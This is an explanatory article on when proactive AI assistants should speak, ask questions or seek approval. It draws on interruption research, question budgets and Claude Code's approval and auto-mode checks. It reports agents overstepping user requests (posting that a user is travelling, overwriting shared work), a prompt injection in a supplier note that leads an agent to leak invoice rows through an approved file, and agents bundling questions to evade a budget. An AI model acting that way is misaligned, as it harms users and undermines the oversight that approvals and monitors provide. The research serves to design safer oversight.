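Spending limits cap the use of the model. Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?* describes a hard limit for the whole organisation and separate limits for individual channels. Administrators get alerts at 75% and 95% of any limit. Claude declines work that would exceed a limit rather than silently cutting it short. The person who asked can then request more money from an administrator without leaving Slack.

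Claude Tag also has a limit on how fast it can work, separate from the budget. According to Anthropic, raising the spending limit won't help someone who has reached the speed limit, and Claude tells the person which of the two applies.

A spending limit is a poor substitute for a limit on messages, because an assistant can bother people while using few tokens and can use many without sending a message. OpenClaw's developers estimated that a single heartbeat check could use about 100,000 tokens if it included the full conversation history, which is more than Ash and Flux used in their whole conversation. Half-hourly checks would use 4.8 million tokens a day, so a budget large enough for them would not have stopped that conversation. OpenClaw reported that starting each check with a fresh history reduced its use to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens.

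Spending limits are still useful against runaway work, and a separate limit for each channel keeps one busy channel from using up the budget for the others.

### The urgent message and the misleading silence

A cap limits urgent and trivial messages alike. Suppose an assistant uses its five tokens on five notices about the same parcel, and a minute later a neighbour emails about water coming through the ceiling. The assistant has to wait up to ten minutes to pass on the warning, or the software discards it. Quiet hours can delay the warning longer. If the email arrives at 22:05, a scheduled check may not find it until eight the next morning.

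The operator can reserve a separate bucket for urgent messages, or let them through during quiet hours. A fixed list of senders or alarm systems can identify the predictable urgent messages, but identifying others takes judgment. Urgent messages also need their own cap, since a malfunctioning agent may treat every message as urgent.

Silence is harder to interpret than a delay. A half-hourly check that sends nothing may have found nothing to report, or it may have failed to log in to the mailbox. The owner naturally assumes that it found nothing.

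OpenClaw catches some of these failures. By default, if a job has somewhere to send alerts, it reports a problem after two consecutive failures, then waits at least an hour before sending another alert. It doesn't repeat an alert for the same cause. After ten consecutive failures, it disables a recurring job and sends a notice.

These rules count only failures that the software can recognise, such as a timeout. If the model runs normally and replies that it couldn't open the mailbox, OpenClaw records a successful run. The owner sees that reply if the job delivers its results. But if the model writes the code word for silence because it has no news, the owner gets neither a result nor an alert. Checks that the software skips outside active hours don't appear in the run history, although the job's status shows the most recent check as skipped.

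Claude Tag's unannounced stop has the same effect. In a channel for rare equipment faults, nobody might post for two weeks. If someone then reports a fault without tagging Claude, Claude is no longer reading, and the team may take its silence to mean it had nothing to add. Attaching the channel to on-call duty would prevent this, as would a scheduled job that reads the channel every morning.

For an important check, an owner can ask for a short weekly message, even when there is no news, stating how many times the check ran and when it last succeeded. If the message doesn't arrive, the owner knows something is wrong. People overlook missing messages, however, so a separate program can watch for the report and raise an alarm if it doesn't come. That program should run on a different machine so that it still works if the assistant's computer crashes.

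## Judging whether a message is worth the interruption

The assistant has to judge whether the neighbour's 22:05 email about water coming through the ceiling is worth waking the owner, who is asleep and can't be asked. The answer can't come from a fixed list of senders. The assistant needs to estimate how likely the owner is to want the message, and weigh the downsides of speaking and of staying silent.

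### A calendar assistant from 1999

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out this way of making the decision. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that watched people read their email and offered to put meetings in their calendars.

When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether to help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed the whole week. If the reader ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared.

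Horvitz's principle is that an agent should act unasked only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. An unwanted offer does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help does more harm, and the agent can act on weaker evidence.

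### What interruptions cost people at work

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) measured some of the effects of interruptions. They asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager and answer three batches of twelve emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question. The questions were about personnel matters in one batch and unrelated topics in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party.

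The participants worked faster when the supervisor interrupted them. Excluding the time they spent on the questions, they took just over 20 minutes per batch, compared with almost 23 minutes without interruptions. They made no more mistakes and were just as polite, though they wrote slightly less. But on a 20-point scale, their average stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9, and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Questions on the same topic as the emails were about as disruptive as unrelated ones, so an assistant can't assume that a relevant message is harmless.

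Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose. An employer who looked only at the finished emails might conclude that the interruptions did no harm. The experiment was too short to show whether people get used to interruptions or wear out. A working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), reported the opposite pattern, with longer task times and no effect on stress. An operator who puts a number on the harm from an interruption is therefore partly guessing.

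Withholding notifications also has drawbacks. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked people to turn off their email notifications for a week. Before then, only about a quarter of notifications had made people switch to their email immediately, so most could apparently wait. But some people checked their email more often that week than before. They knew that notifications distracted them, but they valued knowing what had arrived.

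### The threshold for speaking

An assistant can combine these costs in a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the recipient wants the message. The other three quantities are:

- **B**, the benefit of sending a message the recipient wants
- **M**, the cost of staying silent when the recipient wanted the message
- **C**, the cost of sending a message the recipient doesn't want

Staying silent when nobody wanted the message costs nothing. On average, speaking is worth pB − (1 − p)C, and silence is worth −pM. The assistant should speak if

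pB − (1 − p)C > −pM.

Moving all the terms with p to one side gives p(B + M + C) > C, so the assistant should speak if

p > C / (B + M + C).

Suppose Ana's assistant notices that a supplier has changed a delivery date. If B = 4, M = 2 and C = 3, the threshold is 3/9, or one third. The assistant should tell her if the chance that she needs to know is above one third, even if she probably doesn't, because the message would help her more if she needed it than it would bother her if she didn't.

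Suppose the assistant considers posting the same news in a room of twenty people, only one of whom might need it. If the post would disturb each of them as much as it would have disturbed Ana, C rises to 60 while B and M stay the same, and the threshold becomes 60/66, or about 0.91. An assistant that is 80% sure should send a private message instead of posting in the room.

The threshold rises because the post disturbs twenty people but can help only one. If all twenty needed the news, B would be 80 and M would be 40, and the threshold would return to one third. An assistant therefore has to consider how many people a message would help as well as how many it would disturb.

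A designer can also lower C by making messages easier to ignore. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), an AI tool showed its suggestions as small icons beside the text, which disappeared if the writer ignored them. Participants found this unintrusive. If this design reduced C from 3 to 0.5 in the first example, the threshold would fall to about 8%. A text message that makes someone's phone buzz is much harder to ignore.

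The formula treats each message separately, although the tenth message of the day probably annoys people more than the first. An operator can raise C after each message or keep a cap on the number of messages alongside the formula.

### Asking first and waiting

LookOut could also ask before acting, which bothers the user less than an unwanted action but is slower than doing what the user wants. Suppose a question has a value of 3 if Ana wants the help and -1 if she doesn't. With the other numbers as before, the assistant should stay silent if p is below one sixth, ask if p is between one sixth and two thirds, and act if p is higher. Too many questions are also a burden, so some operators cap their number.

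Waiting is often better than any of these. The formula compares speaking now with never speaking, but an assistant can usually speak later. Suppose Ana will finish a difficult task in ten minutes, and there is a 50% chance that she wants some news. Speaking now is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. If waiting reduces the benefit to 3.5 and the harm of an unwanted message to 1, speaking in ten minutes is worth 0.5 × 3.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.25. The assistant should wait, even though p is above the threshold for speaking now. Someone else might also tell Ana the news in the meantime.

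LookOut waited before offering help with an email. Horvitz found that people preferred to spend longer on a long email before accepting help, so the program could adjust its delay to the length of the message.

In 2005, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a policy called bounded deferral. If someone is busy when an alert arrives, the software holds it until they are free, but never longer than a fixed limit. The 4,803 busy periods the researchers examined among 113 Microsoft employees lasted only 43 seconds on average. They then applied the policy to a week of two people's email records. A four-minute limit would have cut alerts during busy periods from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other.

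These numbers suggest that a short delay may be enough, but the two people didn't work with the delayed alerts. The employees had also chosen their own rules for what counted as busy. A program that follows someone's computer activity can make a reasonable guess about whether they're busy, but an assistant that sees only their messages has much less to go on. In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achloptas and Horvitz later worked out a general method for choosing the limit on the delay.

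A more recent field study supports waiting for a natural break. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional programmers an assistant that made unprompted offers to improve their code. It made 229 offers over five days. Programmers accepted 52% of the reviews it offered just after they had committed changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). When it offered more help just after they had rejected an AI edit, they accepted 31% of the offers and dismissed 62%. One programmer said that these offers felt "like advertisement".

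Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the offers also differed in content. Someone who has just rejected an AI's work may not want more of it. Still, an operator can easily copy the idea by having an assistant comment on a document when its author shares it, rather than while they are writing.

### Two probabilities instead of one

All these calculations depend on p, which the assistant has to estimate. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, split it into two probabilities: that the user needs help, and that the user would accept an offer of help. A programmer may need help with a failing test but be too busy to accept it, while another may accept help that they didn't need. Their agent offers help if

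p(accept) ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p(need) × C_FN).

C_FA is the penalty for a false alarm, and C_FN is the penalty for failing to offer help. Suppose C_FN is twice C_FA. If the user has a 90% chance of needing help, the agent offers help when the chance of acceptance is at least 36%. If the chance of need is only 10%, the chance of acceptance must be at least 83%. When need is certain, the rule is the same as the earlier threshold, with C_FN equal to B + M.

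PRISM starts with a quick estimate and reasons at greater length only if the estimate is close to the threshold. In one test, it used the longer reasoning in about 11% of cases, which improved its decisions with little extra delay.

Fu and colleagues trained a small model to use the PRISM method and tested it on 233 recorded situations from coding, writing and daily life. It recognised almost 99% of the moments when help was welcome. Its false-alarm rate was 22.9%, compared with 27.6% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that had taught it, and 51.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results don't show how PRISM compares with current ones.

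The false-alarm rate here is the share of the agent's offers that were unwelcome, which was still nearly one in four. A panel of three AI models judged whether each offer was welcome. When human volunteers judged them instead, the rate was slightly higher, at 25.9%.

Estimating both probabilities helped. With acceptance alone, the false-alarm rate was 62.5%, and with need alone it was 29.1%. But the estimates have to be calibrated, so that when the model gives a probability of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. Fu and colleagues also tried several thresholds on the small model before its special training, when its probabilities were unreliable. A simple cut-off of 0.5 scored 80.7 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises missed chances and false alarms. The threshold that took need into account scored 70.3, and one based only on the costs scored 46.8. An operator who hasn't checked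 an assistant's estimates should therefore start with a simple cut-off and adjust it with experience.

The paper is also inconsistent about its rule. An appendix gives a different formula, in which the threshold for helping is higher for users who need more help. According to a footnote, the reported results use this formula. The footnote may apply only to one summary measure, but it leaves some doubt about which formula produced the results.

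### Silence, a quick hint or full help

An assistant can also choose how much help to give. In *PASK*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that follows a conversation and, at each turn, stays silent, gives a quick hint based on the conversation so far, or searches its memory of the user to prepare fuller help. It can still decide to say nothing after searching. Xie and colleagues argue that people often can't stop to ask for help, such as during a lecture or a meeting, so an assistant that waits for a question is least useful when they are busiest.

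The system was tested on 100 real sessions with 3,936 turns, of which about 42% called for help. A model only had to decide whether to respond and, if it did, say something appropriate.

| Model | Correct when the user needed help | Correct when the user didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASK's own model | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
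| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |

Many of the models were good at helping or at staying silent, but not at both. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely spoke when it shouldn't have, but it missed most of the chances to help. Some models also became worse at staying silent as a conversation went on. When no response was needed, Gemini 3 Flash stayed silent 96% of the time in the first four turns, but only 73% of the time in turns 57 to 60. An operator who tests an assistant only on short conversations could miss this decline.

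PASK's own model had an advantage because Xie and colleagues had trained it partly on other sessions from the same collection. It still spoke in about 15% of the turns that called for silence, or roughly three times per session. That may be acceptable for a hint on one person's screen, but it would be a lot in a room of twenty people. The average in the table counts both kinds of mistake equally, so an operator choosing a model for a large group should give more weight to the column on silence.

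### When people in a group wanted to hear from the assistant

In a group chat, no moment to speak suits everyone, and the assistant has to guess where the conversation is going. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called PITCH. A transcript doesn't show when people would have welcomed information that nobody gave them, so the researchers asked the people who had taken part in the conversations.

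In the study, 89 participants held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four. Some groups planned a trip or an event, and others discussed a research topic. After chatting for 15 to 25 minutes, the participants reread the conversation and wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a train ticket or the findings of a relevant study. They wrote 384 messages in total and could use a search tool and an AI to draft them.

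Each member of the group then marked the best point in the conversation for each message to appear, along with the earliest and latest acceptable points. They could also say that a message shouldn't appear at all. Afterwards they saw one another's choices and could change their own, but usually didn't. The researchers collected 1,091 of these judgments.

Everyone in the group chose the same best point for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one point that everyone accepted. Some messages fitted in more than one place. A suggestion about snacks, for example, fitted when the group first mentioned food and again when they returned to the subject much later. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a choice as correct if it matched any participant's best point.

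The study tested 15 models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the live version, a model received the conversation one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message. A decision to post was final. In an easier version, the model also received the next five turns. In the easiest, it received the whole conversation and chose where to post the message.

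| Who chose and what they saw | Matched someone's best point | Acceptable to at least one participant |
|---|---|---|
| Models, whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| People, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The people in the live test were paid strangers who hadn't taken part in the conversations. They did somewhat better than the average model, but not better than every model. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched someone's best point 32.8% of the time, and the worst 6.2%. The human sample was small, and the paper gives its size as 192 choices in one place and 331 in another.

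Almost all the badly timed messages came too early. In the live version, 46.4% of the models' choices came before any participant would have accepted the message, and only 1.0% came too late for everyone. The strangers were also too early in 39.7% of cases. On average, the models posted about a quarter of the way through the conversation, while the participants preferred about halfway.

Part of the cause may be that small chances of error add up over many turns, as they do with half-hourly checks. Suppose a message first becomes acceptable at turn 20, and the model has a 3% chance of wrongly posting it at each of the 19 earlier turns. If the errors are independent, it will post too early 44% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁹).

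The models' reasoning suggests another cause. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons that 13 of the models gave for posting. In 92.8% of cases, the posting model argued only that the message was relevant at that point. It argued that the moment was right in 7.0% of cases and considered waiting for a better one in 0.14%.

The instructions may have encouraged this, since the model had to answer yes or no on whether to insert the message now and wasn't told to compare this with waiting. Wang and colleagues suggest testing other instructions. Meanwhile, an operator could easily try asking an assistant whether its message would be more useful later.

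PITCH is a much better test of when to speak than of whether to speak. The participants had written the messages to be helpful, and they rejected them in only 44 of the 1,091 judgments. But many of the messages a real assistant might send aren't worth sending. The participants also made their choices with hindsight. At turn 15, nobody could be sure that the group would discuss hotels at turn 30, so no live assistant could be expected to match the score for the whole conversation.

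Waiting does less harm in chat services with threads, because an assistant can attach a late reply to the message it concerns. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest letting the assistant wait briefly before it contributes. But seeing five more turns improved the models' choices only slightly, so a short delay alone won't solve the problem.

### Two engineers and one bug

Companies that build assistants argue that an assistant that keeps quiet also misses chances to help, because people often don't realise they could ask. Anthropic gives the example of two engineers, Priya and Devon, who are looking into the same bug from different directions. Priya posts a theory about the cause in Slack, and Devon posts evidence that could test it. Neither has time to investigate, and neither asks Claude to.

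Claude Tag's old classifier judged each message separately and would have done nothing both times. Since the change in August 2026, Claude can notice that the two messages concern the same problem and open a thread with an investigation already under way. If the investigation is sound, the benefit is large, because Claude has done work that neither engineer had time for. Claude can do this without anyone mentioning it, but only with the tools and permissions the operator has configured.

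Reading more of the channel should help Claude notice such connections, but it may not stop Claude from speaking too early. The models in the live PITCH test could see everything people had written so far, and they still posted too soon. They did much better only when they could also see what came next. Devon might have been about to write that he had fixed the bug.

Anthropic writes that an annoying agent is "worse than an unhelpful one", and that in most channels Claude should say nothing about most messages. It grades Claude's choices on how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person would be better placed to answer. The last criterion should encourage Claude to give colleagues a chance to reply first.

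According to Anthropic, Claude is now "roughly 30% better" at deciding when to respond without being asked. Anthropic doesn't say how it measured this or how good the old classifier was. If the old classifier was right 60% of the time, the claim could mean that Claude is now right 78% of the time, or that it makes 30% fewer mistakes and is right 72% of the time. Anthropic also doesn't separate needless replies from missed chances to help, so Claude could have improved overall while interrupting people more often, if it also helped them more often. It is also unclear whether the people in the channels noticed any improvement.

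An operator can collect better evidence about their own channels before letting an assistant speak. LookOut had a mode in which it took no action but showed a red check mark whenever it would have offered help. An assistant could similarly spend two weeks writing its proposed messages to a private log, and members of the channel could then mark which ones they would have wanted, and when. The operator could use their answers to measure how often the assistant would have been wrong to speak and to check its probability estimates. To measure how often it was wrong to stay silent, members would also need to note when they could have used help but the log was empty.

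## Questions and approval requests as a cost to the user

An assistant that can't tell what its owner wants can ask. As a safeguard, operators also make assistants wait for a person's approval before taking risky actions. But each question or approval request is another message, and people who get many of them stop reading them. Adding approval steps to make an assistant safer may therefore lead its owner to approve everything.

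### A budget for optional questions

An interruption budget limits how many optional questions an agent may ask its user during one task. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets of one, two and three questions on customer-service agents.

The agent has a budget for optional questions, which include requests for clarification, confirmations it chooses to ask for, and suggestions that need a response. Exchanges that the company's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity or getting a mandatory confirmation, don't count against the budget, but a message that combines a required request with an optional one does. The agent doesn't have to use the whole budget. Once it has, the software blocks further optional questions and tells the agent to continue with what it knows.

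A language model classifies questions as optional or not. On 100 test cases, its labels matched human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

The budget counts messages, so an agent can get around it by putting several questions in one message. The share of the agents' optional messages that contained more than one question rose from 52.5% with no limit to 64.1% with a budget of one. Even so, the total number of separate questions fell by about two thirds.

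### What one question costs

A simple count treats a useful question and a pointless one alike. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks a customer to confirm the only order they have, while another proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. Each has asked once. Zhang and colleagues therefore add two surcharges to the count:

attention cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

A separate language model scores each question's readability (r, out of 20) and value (v, out of 10). It rates a question as valuable only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. A question's cost ranges from 1 to 3, and a conversation's cost is the sum for all its optional questions.

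Suppose an assistant is booking a restaurant for Ana and asks whether she prefers the table at seven or the one at nine. If the question scores 16 for readability and 9 for value, it costs

1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3.

Later the assistant sends a long, confusing message asking her to confirm a phone number she has already given. With 10 for readability and 2 for value, that costs

1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3.

The formula assigns a higher cost to two questions like the second (4.6) than to three like the first (3.9). It doesn't account for timing, so a question has the same cost at noon as at midnight. An operator who cares about timing still needs something like the speaking threshold.

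### What the budgets saved

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on retail, airline and telecom support and on online shopping. GPT-5.5 played the customers, who started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. With no limit on questions, the models asked an average of 2.8 optional questions per conversation.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
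|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Task reward is the benchmark's score for doing the job correctly. It makes the question budgets look better than they should, because agents that asked nothing still scored about 35 out of 100, compared with 49 for agents that could ask freely. The last column shows only the points that asking added, and agents limited to one question lost half of them.

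The loss also depended on the task. In online shopping, an assistant that asked a single question kept 93% of the gain, because it could ask about several requirements in one message. In the three support domains, it kept only 20% to 35%.

Telling agents to ask sparingly, without setting a cap, reduced the attention cost by only 16%. In online shopping, agents with a budget of three had a 10% higher attention cost than agents with no limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mention of the budget in the agents' instructions, which can encourage questions.

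Some models asked much more useful questions than others. In telecom support with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. An operator can reasonably let a model ask more questions if it uses them well.

### Checking a question against earlier answers

A budget limits the number of questions but doesn't help the agent choose them. Zhang and colleagues added a step called memory-guided review:

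1. The agent drafts a message to the user.
2. The software sends required requests straight through and holds optional questions for review.
3. The same model, in a separate call, compares the question with a record of the user's earlier answers, recent results from tools, and the remaining budget.
4. It approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it.

The record keeps the user's replies word for word, and the model can't rewrite them. Facts from tools go in a separate summary, because finding a larger size in stock doesn't mean the customer wants it.

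At the same budget, the review cut attention cost by a further 13%, while the average reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions alike, and agents earned less reward than unreviewed agents with the same attention cost. The full review added about eight seconds of model time per conversation.

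The review worked poorly in online shopping, where the reviewer often treated the options on a product page as if they were the shopper's preferences. For example, it might block a question about waist size because the page listed the sizes. About 95% of the questions it blocked in shopping tasks concerned requirements the shopper hadn't been asked to reveal at the start. When the researchers required the reviewer to give a specific reason for each block, three models gained an average of five points. An operator who uses such a review should read the blocked questions as well as the delivered ones.

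### Whether the cost matches what people feel

To check the measure, two annotators judged which conversation in each pair was more tiring, without seeing the scores. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators chose the conversation with the higher attention cost in 75% of their answers.

Nearly all of this came from the value score, which matched their answers 73.6% of the time on its own. Readability alone matched them 57.3% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. An operator could probably get most of the benefit by counting questions and marking the avoidable ones. However, the researchers had picked pairs that placed clearly different burdens on the user, and the annotators were reading other people's conversations, which is less annoying than being interrupted.

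The simulated customers are a bigger weakness. They were never busy or asleep, and the results depended on how readily they volunteered information. With GPT-6-Astra and a budget of one, memory-guided review raised the reward by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what the agent asked for. Under the benchmarks' original instructions, it lowered the reward by 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues say it is not known which version is more realistic.

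Budgets also helped less in a separate test on research questions, where caps of one to eight questions cut the attention cost by about 16% but lowered the reward from 32.7 to 29.6.

### How often people approve without reading

An agent may get the user the wrong trousers if it skips a useful question, but it may do serious damage if the user approves a request without reading it. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked before running commands or changing files.

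Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval requests. It used "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the acceptance rate at 97%.

Most commands are harmless, and even a careful reader would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment in the August article gives stronger evidence of carelessness. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work, and partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

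The testers may have cared less than they would about their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. Still, the decline over a session is what fatigue would produce.

Many people turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. People had little reason to read such requests, and the paper concludes that these requests drive users to choose "always allow".

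### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Doctors had the same problem long before AI agents, with prescribing software that warns about allergies, doses and drug interactions. The more often they see a type of alert, the less they respond to it, which is called alert fatigue. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, fatigue from one type of alert may also make doctors respond less to others. An assistant's owner who has dismissed ten requests about calendar invitations may then dismiss one about an email to a client.

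*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, for instance because the patient had already taken the drug safely. But all five studies that looked at harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

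Hospitals can make alert systems more acceptable to doctors by sending fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept the system.

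### Asking only before actions that can't be undone

An operator can save approval requests for actions that are hard to reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person for approval. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. An email assistant might file and label messages without asking, never send passwords, and ask before writing to a new client.

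If the software wrongly labels an action as safe, it won't ask anyone to approve it. A more basic problem for messaging assistants is that sent messages can rarely be undone. A strict rule requiring approval for irreversible actions would therefore apply to every message, even a reply that says "thanks".

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests a countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. An operator could apply the same idea to messages by holding each one for five minutes before sending, so that the owner can cancel it but doesn't have to approve it. This doesn't protect an owner who is asleep during the countdown.

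An approval request that covers only the last step can also look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, and the user approves because the recipient and file name look right.

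Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
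| The same facts, with the combined effect in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last design showed people, for instance, that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the log was uncertain, but both did much better than the short description. Both also took at least twice as long to read, which is a good reason to send fewer requests. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

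### Grouping requests together

An agent can ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Users seem to read plans more carefully, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

Approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it. A user who approves "tell the suppliers about the new address" hasn't seen the wording or the list of recipients. The agent may also read a hostile email after the approval but before it sends anything.

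Checking everything at the end avoids repeated interruptions, but mistakes have more time to accumulate. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), seven of eight people in a preliminary study disliked a single final check, partly because an early error could spoil all the later work. The researchers then tested checks at intermediate points, chosen by weighing the time spent checking against the time needed to redo failed work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these to one check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with them.

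The last useful time to check a messaging assistant's work is just before it sends anything. The owner could review ten drafts together at five o'clock, but might skim them and miss one addressed to the wrong person. Listing new recipients and attachments at the top of the batch would make such a mistake easier to spot.

### Standing permission within limits

An owner who always approves the same kind of message can give permission in advance. This works well for a narrow rule, such as letting the assistant confirm appointments with one dentist, but people often choose much broader rules. By June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let it run any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing every command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly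 warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the agent may do.

Yan found a different problem when people wrote rules more cautiously. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

In one study, some participants reviewed each action, while others first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rule-setters could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent then asked about actions outside the task, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among participants who reviewed every action. Perhaps having set a rule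 made them feel protected, but the study doesn't show why.

Yan suggests that the software offer narrower rules based on repeated choices. If someone keeps approving messages to the same recipient, it could propose allowing that recipient while still asking about new ones. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise caution in *Let the Agent Do It?*. From 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, they concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. An owner should therefore confirm any such rule, and it should expire after a few months.

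### Letting a second model screen routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a check by another model. A quick first check flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions. The checking model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This prevents a misguided agent's explanations from influencing the check, and keeps instructions hidden in an email from reaching the checking model directly.

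If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's experiment, the second model stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the human testers did. The testers caught only six that it missed, so having them review everything as well would have raised the total to 943.

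It is weak at judging whether the user has consented. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, it could treat a request to clean up code as permission to overwrite shared work. Similarly, an email assistant could take "sort out Sunday's dinner" as permission to cancel the booking.

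These tests were mostly about code, and a model may find it harder to judge whether an email would embarrass the assistant's owner. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own code but manually reviews work that touches other teams. By that standard, most of a messaging assistant's output needs manual review.

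Claude Tag combines these methods when Claude uses someone's personal accounts in a channel. According to *Claude Tag*, a web guide to the product, the person can refuse, let Claude post the results directly, or review each result first, and can apply that choice to future requests. If Claude posts directly, a check holds back results that seem to contain sensitive material, such as salaries or medical information. Anthropic's documentation calls this check "a screen, not a guarantee", and the check doesn't account for whether the other channel members have access to the same information. Companies on the Enterprise plan can require review of every message, but the evidence on fatigue suggests that people will read less carefully as they review more messages.

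A second model also can't help much if people approve whatever it passes on to them. In Yan's study, another group of participants had a model that allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent them the other ten for approval, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time, even though they had fewer requests to read.

### Messages that should never count against a budget

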